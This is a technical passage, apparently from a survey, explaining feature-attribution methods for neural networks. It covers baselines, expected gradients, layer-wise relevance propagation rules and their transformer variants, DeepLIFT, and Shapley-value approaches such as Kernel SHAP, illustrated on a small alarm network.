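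Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines. One sets every pixel to the permitted value furthest from its own, so no pixel matches its baseline. But the result is close to a negative of the photograph, so it still contains a lot of information about it. A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing information, but the resulting map favours edges and fine texture because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise is not biased towards any colour, though any single noise image will happen to match some pixels and leave false gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images removes these gaps.

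Sturmfels and colleagues then tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. They did not name a best baseline, but uniform noise and baselines from the training data did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that a baseline may do better when the test removes pixels in the same way that the baseline represents absence.

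### Expected gradients

Baselines from the training data come from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Their method, *expected gradients*, averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ from the training distribution D:

EGi(x) = E[(xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ from D and α uniform between 0 and 1

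The software picks a random training example and a random point on the line between it and the input, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the input minus the example. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the training data. If the alarm's past readings were (0, 0) half the time and (2, 0) the other half, its scores would be the average of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5), which is (0.25, 0.75).

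Absence now means that the feature could have any of its usual values. The scores explain why this case differs from a typical one. A black pixel can receive credit because most training images have another colour there. The user still has to decide which data count as typical, and this choice can change the ranking, as with the lender's two averages.

When Erion and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, usually by a few percent. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients need more samples before the scores add up properly. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) makes the more serious objection that expected gradients often overrate irrelevant background. One possible reason is that a photograph's background differs from the backgrounds of other photographs as much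 as its main object does. Captum Insights could not average over baselines because it allowed only one.

Picking the baseline that gives the best-looking map is risky, because a map can look convincing without showing what the network relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this by altering a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct answer, then training a network that got over 99% right. Removing the corner confirmed that the network depended heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digit and looked far more convincing.

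### Unfamiliar inputs and other paths

Ablation and integrated gradients both run the model on inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph with a grey rectangle in it or one faded almost to black. Sundararajan and colleagues object that when a test removes pixels, the output may drop only because the network has never seen such a picture. Sturmfels and colleagues reply that the faded images in integrated gradients have the same problem. In the photographs they tested, the output rose sharply near the start of the path and then levelled off, so most of the score came from the darkest images, which look least like the training data.

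Starting from a training image gives the path a realistic beginning, but the input halfway along it is two images superimposed. With text, even the starting point is artificial, because the usual baseline is a list of zeros, which is not a valid input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zeros are the limiting case of an unimportant word.

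Other researchers keep the baseline and change the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, use the model's gradients to choose the path, so that the least important features change first. In their example of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot than the straight line did. They also prove that the method preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a path that gradually removes blur from the photograph. The tint library, which builds on Captum, includes a geodesic version, which follows a shortest path under a measure other than ordinary distance.

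If the path depends on the model, linearity generally fails, because the path for the sum of two models need not match the path for either. The choice of path also leaves a lot of freedom. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), paths without detours can give the alarm any split from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and all of them satisfy completeness. A cleaner heat map is therefore weak grounds for preferring a path. Evidence that the model can sensibly handle the inputs along the path would be better grounds.

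## Conservation: passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a prediction with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The backward pass starts with the output as an amount of *relevance*. It divides this amount among the units that fed the output, divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues down to the features. Every layer must hold the same total:

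f(x) = … = Σj Rj = Σi Ri = … = Σd Rd

Here j and i index the units of two neighbouring layers, and d indexes the features. This property, *conservation*, resembles completeness, except that the scores add up to the whole output rather than to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline.

Relevance scores can satisfy conservation and still make no sense. For example, if a unit adds contributions of 3 and −2 to get 1, splitting that 1 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The total is preserved, but the −2 is counted as support. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can meet.

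### The rules

Let ai be the output of unit i and wij the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above. Unit i contributes zij = ai · wij to unit j, whose sum is zj = Σi zij + bj. The added constant bj is the unit's *bias*. The *0 rule* divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to the contributions:

Ri = Σj (zij / zj) · Rj

A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. LRP therefore doesn't need slopes, and Bach and colleagues also applied it to an image classifier whose calculation includes a discontinuous step.

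At (1, 3), the two units of the alarm network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) output 1 and 0. All the relevance goes to the first unit and from there to x1, so the scores are (1, 0).

For readings that are never negative, the network ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes min(x1, x2). When x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, its units output 3 and 2. Their relevances are their contributions to the network's output, 3 and −2. The first unit's relevance all goes to x2, its only input. The second unit's inputs sum to 3 − 1 = 2, so x2 receives (3/2) · (−2) = −3 and x1 receives (−1/2) · (−2) = 1. The totals are again 1 for x1 and 3 − 3 = 0 for x2.

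Large amounts can cancel like this in any layer, and the 0 rule becomes unstable when a sum is close to zero. If the contributions are 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into 300 and −299. The *epsilon rule* keeps the denominator away from zero:

Ri = Σj zij / (zj + ε · sign(zj)) · Rj

However, ε absorbs some relevance. With ε = 0.1, the scores on the first alarm network shrink from (1, 0) to (0.83, 0), and a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

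The *gamma rule* favours positive contributions by increasing every positive weight:

Ri = Σj ai(wij + γwij⁺) / Σk ak(wkj + γwkj⁺) · Rj, where w⁺ = max(0, w)

With γ = 0 this is the 0 rule. The *alpha-beta rule* treats the positive and negative parts of the contributions, z⁺ and z⁻, separately:

Ri = Σj (α · zij⁺ / Σk zkj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / Σk zkj⁻) · Rj, where α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues write β with the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1. In both rules, the sums in the denominators include the biases. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp heat maps. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance, and no score can be negative if the output is positive. When activations are never negative, the gamma rule approaches this positive-only rule as γ grows.

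Users usually apply different rules to different layers. Near the output, where units combine evidence for and against a class, users keep negative contributions by applying the 0 or epsilon rule. In the convolutional layers below, which slide small filters across the image, the 0 rule tends to give noisy maps, so users apply the gamma or alpha-beta rule instead. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the final layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule to its convolutional layers.

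All the rules above give black pixels a score of 0, as gradient times input does, so the pixels may need a different rule. The *w² rule* divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so black pixels can also receive nonzero scores.

The drawback of all this choice, according to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), is that users have to adjust the parameters, or the mixture of rules, to each dataset.

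### What biases absorb

A bias contributes to a unit's sum, so it receives the share bj/zj of the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues treat it as an extra unit whose output is always 1. The total relevance is then preserved, but the part assigned to biases never reaches a feature.

The bias can absorb all the relevance, as it does in the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. There the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant, and x scores 0.

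Users can instead spread the bias's share evenly over the unit's inputs, or leave biases out of the calculation. Setting all biases to zero also provides a way to check the software. The scores must then add up to the logit, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

### The 0 rule is gradient times input

Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that in ReLU networks the 0 rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that each unit in some layer has a relevance equal to its output times the slope of the target with respect to it, Rj = aj · gj. This is true at the top, where the slope is 1. If unit j is on, its output equals its sum, aj = zj, so the 0 rule passes down

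(zij / zj) · zj · gj = ai · wij · gj

If unit j is off, its output and relevance are both 0. Summed over all j, the relevance passed to unit i equals its output ai times the slope that backpropagation would compute for it. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and so on down to the features, where Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi.

The equality also holds in networks with biases, as long as the biases keep what they absorb.

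In a ReLU network, LRP's 0 rule is just another way of computing gradient times input, so it has the same problems with saturation and scattered gradients. Anything LRP adds must come from its other rules, which deliberately differ from the gradient.

### DeepLIFT: conservation with a baseline

DeepLIFT, the method with which Shrikumar and colleagues found both DNA patterns, passes back differences from a baseline. The software runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records every unit's sum, z and z′, and output, h and h′. The *Rescale rule* then replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio

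m = (h − h′) / (z − z′)

The calculation then proceeds like backpropagation. It multiplies the weights and ratios along each path, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum for feature i by xi − x′i. Each step accounts exactly for the difference in a unit's output, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from a baseline of 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU unit's sum from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in sum is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so the score for x is (−1) · ½ · (−1) · 2 = 1. The bias receives no relevance because it is the same in both runs.

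DeepLIFT gives both alarm networks the scores (1, 0) with the baseline (0, 0). With the baseline (2, 0), it gives both (−0.5, 1.5), the same scores as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only the two runs and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need a gradient at every point on the path. In deeper networks, the two methods can give different scores.

### One function, two networks

The positive-only rule gives the two alarm networks different scores. In ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), only the first unit contributes positively to the output. It receives the full relevance of 1 and passes it to x2, so the scores are (0, 1). In ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the full relevance goes to x1, so the scores are (1, 0).

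| Rule at (1, 3) | ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | (0.83, 0) | (0.87, 0.04) |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider such a result disqualifying, because it violates implementation invariance. Their objection, applied to the alarm, runs as follows:

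1. The two networks give the same output for every possible pair of readings.
2. The output therefore depends on the readings in exactly the same way in both.
3. A feature attribution should describe how the output depends on the features.
4. So the two networks should receive the same scores.
5. The positive-only rule gives them opposite scores, so it does not describe how the output depends on the features.

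A defender of LRP can argue that an attribution should describe more than how the output depends on the input. Bach and colleagues wanted the backward pass to "reflect the messages passed during classification time". On this view, the scores explain how a network computes its output, and the two alarms compute theirs differently. If the subtracting unit broke and always output 0, the alarm that starts from x2 would rise from 1 to 3, while the other would still output 1. An engineer who wants to repair or shrink a network has good reason to care about that difference.

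This reply seems right in principle, but it does not justify the score (0, 1). In the network that starts from x2, the subtracting unit reduces the 3 to 1, and the positive-only rule discards this step. The score therefore describes the computation poorly too.

The positive-only rule can also give credit to a feature that never affects the output, which Sarpong and Commey mention as a possibility with some LRP rules. For instance, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) equals x1 for all non-negative inputs. At (1, 3), the two ReLU units output 4 and 3, so the function outputs 1. The positive-only rule assigns all of this 1 to the first unit and then divides it between x1 and x2 in the ratio 1 to 3, so x2 scores 0.75. The 0 rule gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

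Defenders also need to decide which differences in computation should count. Many image networks contain batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs. After training, software can merge this step into the neighbouring layer without changing any prediction. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) does this before applying LRP in some of its tests, following a recommendation in the LRP literature. The recommendation makes sense only if some differences between implementations should not count.

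DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant either. The function ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), which Captum's tutorial uses, always equals ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). At (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first version and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

If the rules disagree, users need a reason for choosing one. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) tried to derive the rules from a standard result of calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point x̃ by a linear one:

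f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σi ∂f/∂xi(x̃) · (xi − x̃i)

If x̃ is a *root point*, where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide up the whole output and can serve as scores. This works badly when applied to an entire deep network. A root point may be hard to find, the gradient is noisy, and the nearest root may differ from the input by a change too small for a person to see. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one layer at a time. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the units in the layer below, finds a root point for that simple function, and then moves down a layer.

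The choice of root point determines the rule. The alarm unit ReLU(x2 − x1) outputs 2 at (1, 3), and its output reaches zero wherever x1 = x2. Three possible root points divide the 2 as follows:

- Shrinking both readings to the root point (0, 0) gives x1 a score of −1 · (1 − 0) = −1 and x2 a score of 1 · (3 − 0) = 3, as the 0 rule does.
- Lowering only x2, which has the positive weight, leads to the root point (1, 1) and the scores (0, 2), as in the positive-only rule.
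- Taking the shortest way to the line x1 = x2 leads to the root point (2, 2) and the scores (1, 1), as in the w² rule.

All three divisions add up to 2. The original theory recommended a root point that is a possible input to the layer. This favours the positive-only rule for a layer that follows a ReLU, because its inputs are never negative. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the theory covers the alpha-beta rule only for α = 1 and β = 0.

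*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) found that the theory does not justify the rules. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies on the same piece as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer does not relax this requirement, because the root points must still stay within the piece that the rest of the network defines. The usual rules do not ensure that they do. For example, in a small three-layer network with random weights, only 38.7% of the root points behind the gamma rule with γ = 1 had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary but not sufficient condition for lying on the same piece. The network was untrained, so this figure doesn't show how often root points violate the requirement in practice.

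When the root points are restricted to the right piece, the scores depend on whether those points move with the input. If they stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the scores reduce to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is closely related to gradient times input. If they move, the formula also includes the rate at which they move. The theory hardly restricts this rate, so a suitable choice can justify any scores. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, but some rules may still give good scores, which is a question for experiments.

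### Losing the later layers

One experimental check is to compare relevance maps for different classes on the same image. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) computed maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. With the positive-only rule, the two maps were almost identical.

The cause is repeated averaging. Under the positive-only rule, each unit divides its relevance into shares that are never negative. Suppose every layer has two units, left and right. The left unit passes 60% of its relevance to the left unit below and 40% to the right one, and the right unit does the opposite. If all the relevance for "cat" starts on the left, the amounts in successive layers are

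(1, 0) → (0.6, 0.4) → (0.52, 0.48) → (0.504, 0.496)

If all the relevance for "dog" starts on the right, three layers bring it to (0.496, 0.504), so the two starting points give almost the same result. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and software usually removes the scale before displaying it.

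Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs and two large image networks. They inserted random relevance at a late layer, passed it down, and compared the results of different random starts. For most of the modified rules they tested, the results converged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly in one of the networks, but the maps were noisy.

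The 0 rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged too. So negative relevance, which makes maps harder to read, also carries information about the class.

Combining different rules helps only partly. With the 0 rule in the final layers and the alpha-beta rule below, the maps for one network did respond to changes in the later layers. But mostly, whole regions became brighter or dimmer while the fine detail within them stayed the same. In a network with 50 layers, the combination did not solve the problem.

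A map can also mark the right object without explaining the answer. *CLEVR-XAI* tested networks that answer questions about pictures of simple objects, and the positive-only rule did well at highlighting the object the question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question changed the maps noticeably, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer hardly changed them. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the maps could reflect the question without reflecting how the network chose between answers.

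*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores of the inputs. Read this way, the maps have a purpose, but they are no longer meant to divide one output among the features.

### Attention and normalization

Most current language models are *transformers*, and standard LRP rules do not cover two of their main operations. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an *attention* layer, the new representation of token j is a weighted average of lists of numbers, called values, that the layer computes from the tokens:

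Oj = Σi Aji · Vi

The attention weight Aji is how much token j draws on token i. It comes from a softmax over match scores between the tokens, so, like Vi, it depends on the input. Dividing the relevance of their product between Aji and Vi is the same problem as dividing the relevance of x1 · x2 between x1 and x2.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. This method, known as CP-LRP, explains which information the attention layer passed on, but not why it attended to particular tokens.

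*Layer normalization* subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result practically unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero. If LRP used the gradient as its linear approximation, more than 99% of the relevance would go to the approximation's constant term instead of the inputs. CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the step linear and preserves the total relevance.

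Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) kept this treatment of normalization in *AttnLRP* but changed the treatment of attention. AttnLRP gives half the relevance of each product Aji · Vi to the attention weight and half to the value, which is also the Shapley answer with a zero baseline. The weight's half then passes through the softmax. If xi is a match score, si the resulting attention weight, and R′i the relevance of that weight, then

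Ri = xi · (R′i − si · Σj R′j)

This rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. It does not preserve the total relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not. Even if all match scores are zero, a softmax over N tokens gives each token a weight of 1/N, and this default weight acts like a bias.

One test of the scores removes tokens or image patches in order of relevance, and a higher result is better. For next-word prediction with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. For an image transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. Nearly all the improvement on images therefore came from the gamma rule rather than the new attention rules.

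### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Arras and colleagues made AttnLRP simpler to compute. Their software splits each product into two halves and treats one half as a constant during the backward pass. This halves the gradient without changing the prediction, so ordinary gradient times input gives the AttnLRP scores. Their software ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original.

Their comparison also made the choice of rule less clear. They used sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and computed relevance scores for the difference between the two verbs' logits. The subject should then be among the highest-scoring tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was among the top two in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with constant attention weights. For the small version of GPT-2, constant weights did slightly better, with 74% against 71% for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues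 could not explain why the model families differed.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods break conservation in transformers by ignoring the relevance that belongs to a word's position. Some models encode word order by adding a list of numbers for the position to the list for the word. If the word contributes 2 and the position 1 to a sum of 3, a third of the relevance is lost. Their method treats each word and its position as a pair of inputs and passes relevance to both. Other models, including Llama, bring in position inside every attention layer, so the method collects position relevance in each layer. This restores conservation in the backward pass, but the final score for each token adds up only positive relevance, so the displayed scores need not sum to the output.

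*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* by You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raised the problem of implementation invariance again. Its example applies AttnLRP's equal split to the product x1 · x2 · x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the program computes (x1 · x2) · x3, then x3 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x1 · (x2 · x3), then x1 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. This difference is hard to defend as a fact about how the model reaches its answer, because the programmer chooses where to put the brackets. Treating the three factors as one product would give 8 each.

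You et al. then built two image networks with simplified attention layers and identical weights, which differed only in the order of multiplication. The networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly. This test cannot be applied directly to standard attention, which has a softmax between the products, so the size of the effect in ordinary transformers remains unknown.

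They also compared LRP scores with scores from ablating one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation with ablation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which suggests that passing relevance through the softmax introduces error. On longer reviews the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. But ablation scores need not add up to the output (for the product above, each factor gets 24), so LRP scores need not match them. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP (0.83 against 0.79).

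*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is generating text, to reduce false statements about images. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which reduces the work of adapting LRP to new architectures. DynamicLRP follows the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch records for computing gradients, and applies a rule at each operation. A rule for multiplication therefore works in any network that multiplies. But this graph also depends on where brackets are placed in the code, so DynamicLRP does not by itself make the scores independent of how the program was written.

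## Fair shares: Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. In feature attribution, the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

### Coalition games

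A *coalition game* has d players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every group S of players. The empty group earns v(∅) = 0. When player i joins a group S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount depends on who is already in the group, so the *Shapley value* averages it over all the orders in which the players could arrive:

φi = Σ_S w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

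The sum runs over all groups S without player i. The weight w(S) is the proportion of the d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the payoff of the whole group, as in completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
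- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if the payoffs of two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

To turn a model into a game, the user has to define the model's output when only the features in S are known. The simplest choice, as in ablation, is to set the other features to their baseline values. Then v(S) is the resulting output minus the output at the baseline.

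### The alarm in both orders

With the readings (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the alarm min(x1, x2) outputs 0 when either sensor is present alone and 1 when both are. There are two orders of arrival:

- x1 arrives first and leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0. Then x2 raises it to min(1, 3) = 1. The contributions are 0 and 1.
- x2 arrives first and leaves the output at min(0, 3) = 0. Then x1 raises it to 1. The contributions are 1 and 0.

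The average is (½, ½), while integrated gradients give (1, 0) for the same model, input and baseline. The methods differ only in how they change the sensor readings. The Shapley calculation switches each sensor straight from its baseline to its full reading, so the scores would still be (½, ½) if x2 read 300. Integrated gradients raise both readings together, and x1 stays lower the whole way, so it gets the full score.

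*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how the answer (½, ½) turns into (1, 0). The procedure divides each sensor's rise into equal steps, treats every step as a player, and adds up the Shapley values of each sensor's steps. With one step per sensor, the scores are (½, ½). With two steps they become (⅔, ⅓), with three (¾, ¼), and as the steps get smaller they approach (1, 0).

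Each method also has a property that the other lacks. If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its Shapley value. Integrated gradients lack this property, since the score of x2 drops to 0 when x2 rises past x1. Sundararajan and Najmi also consider (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), where only the sum of the features matters. Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 in the same ratio as the inputs, into 180 and 36, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

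So both answers for the alarm are reasonable. An engineer has reason to credit both sensors equally when asking which ones the alarm needed to sound, but to credit x1 when asking which reading held the output at 1.

### Three games with one name

People use "Shapley value" for scores from at least three different games, which represent absence differently:

- The *baseline* game gives missing features their values in one chosen input x′, as in the alarm example.
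- The *interventional* game, v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)] − E[f(X)], fills in missing features from the data without regard to the known values, and averages the outputs. Some writers call it marginal.
- The *conditional* game, v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS] − E[f(X)], averages only over cases that match the known values. It also goes by the name observational.

Suppose a lender's model is given only an applicant's high income. The interventional game takes the missing address and occupation from any customer, while the conditional game takes them only from customers with the same income.

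Interventional scores are averages of baseline scores. If the alarm's past readings were (0, 0) half the time and (2, 0) the other half, the two baselines give scores of (½, ½) and (−½, 1½), so the interventional scores are (0, 1). Some versions draw each missing feature separately, while others draw them together from one example, which preserves the dependence between them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice also affects the results. If x1 and x2 are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half, the average of x1 · x2 is ½, but drawing the two values separately lowers it to ¼.

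When the features are independent of each other, the interventional and conditional games coincide. For a linear model they then give wi · (xi − E[xi]), the familiar score with the average as the baseline. Correlation separates them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the average outputs and the scores are:

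| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

If x2 = 1, then x1 = 1 too, so learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The conditional game therefore gives x2 half the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

### Interventional or conditional?

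Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional game. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features are independent when estimating them. This assumption in effect replaces the conditional game with the interventional one.

Janzing and colleagues argue that this supposed approximation is the right quantity and that the definition is wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers fed into the program, and only the numbers cause the output. To find the effect of one input, a user has to set it and leave the others at their usual values. Setting an input does not change the others, even if the real features are correlated, whereas observing its value gives information about them. The expected output after setting the inputs in S is therefore E[f(xS, Xrest)], as in the interventional game. The argument does not require knowing what causes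 what outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

One argument for the conditional game is that the interventional game can rely on unrealistic inputs. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature from another example breaks this relation, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that cannot occur. Developers could also exploit such inputs to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite models that other researchers built to discriminate in real cases while behaving fairly on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates.

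The conditional game can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received conditional credit even though it was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. If a company has left a sensitive feature out of its model, such credit could reveal that other features are acting as proxies for it.

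Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data. To support the claim about interventional scores, they ranked the features of loan applicants by each kind of score and set the highest-ranked features to their averages. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change that this replacement produces.

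For the second half, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because their model tended to use one gene from a correlated group and not the others. But interventional scores gave a similar result with a model that spread its weights over correlated genes, so one can change the model instead of the game.

Conditional scores are also difficult to estimate. Suppose each of an applicant's values occurs only once in the training data. Knowing any one of them then identifies the applicant, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten features. Conditional scores gave credit to the seven unused features, and when the researchers added a little noise to the data, all ten scores became equal.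 Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

A redundant column can also change the scores. For example, a model might multiply two independent coin flips, a and b, each +1 or −1. When both are +1, the output is 1, and each flip gets ½. If we add a column c that copies b, then in the conditional game a gets ⅔ and b and c get ⅙ each, because a is added after at least one of b and c in two thirds of the orders. The predictions are the same, but a's share has risen from ½ to ⅔, and b and c together get only ⅓. Kumar and colleagues prove this effect in general and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason alone.

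Knowing what causes what can resolve some of these cases. If b causes c, one can count only the orders in which b arrives before c, which gives c a score of 0. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead counts all orders and divides each feature's effect into a direct part and a part that acts through other features. Both approaches require assumptions about the world that one cannot derive from the model.

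The causal argument for the interventional game seems persuasive for debugging a given model, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs. A user looking for proxies or for causes in the data may instead want the conditional game, because it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula needs the payoff of every possible group of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion groups, and each additional feature doubles that number.

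Kernel SHAP works with any model. Like LIME, it switches features off at random and fits a linear function to the outputs, but it weights the groups so that the coefficients are Shapley values. It chooses the scores φi that minimize

Σ_S π(S) · (v(S) − Σ_{i in S} φi)², where π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces the scores to add up to the value of v for all features. Among the other groups, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With ten features, a group of one gets 70 times the weight of a group of five.

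For the alarm, the two single-sensor groups have equal weight and a payoff of 0 each, so the fit minimizes φ1² + φ2² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 1. The result is again (½, ½).

The fit gives exact Shapley values when it includes all groups. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples groups, and by default it estimates the interventional game, as Sarpong and Commey note. Each sampled group then requires one model run for each example that supplies missing values. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), an accurate estimate needs thousands of groups per input, which is impractical for large models that process images and text.

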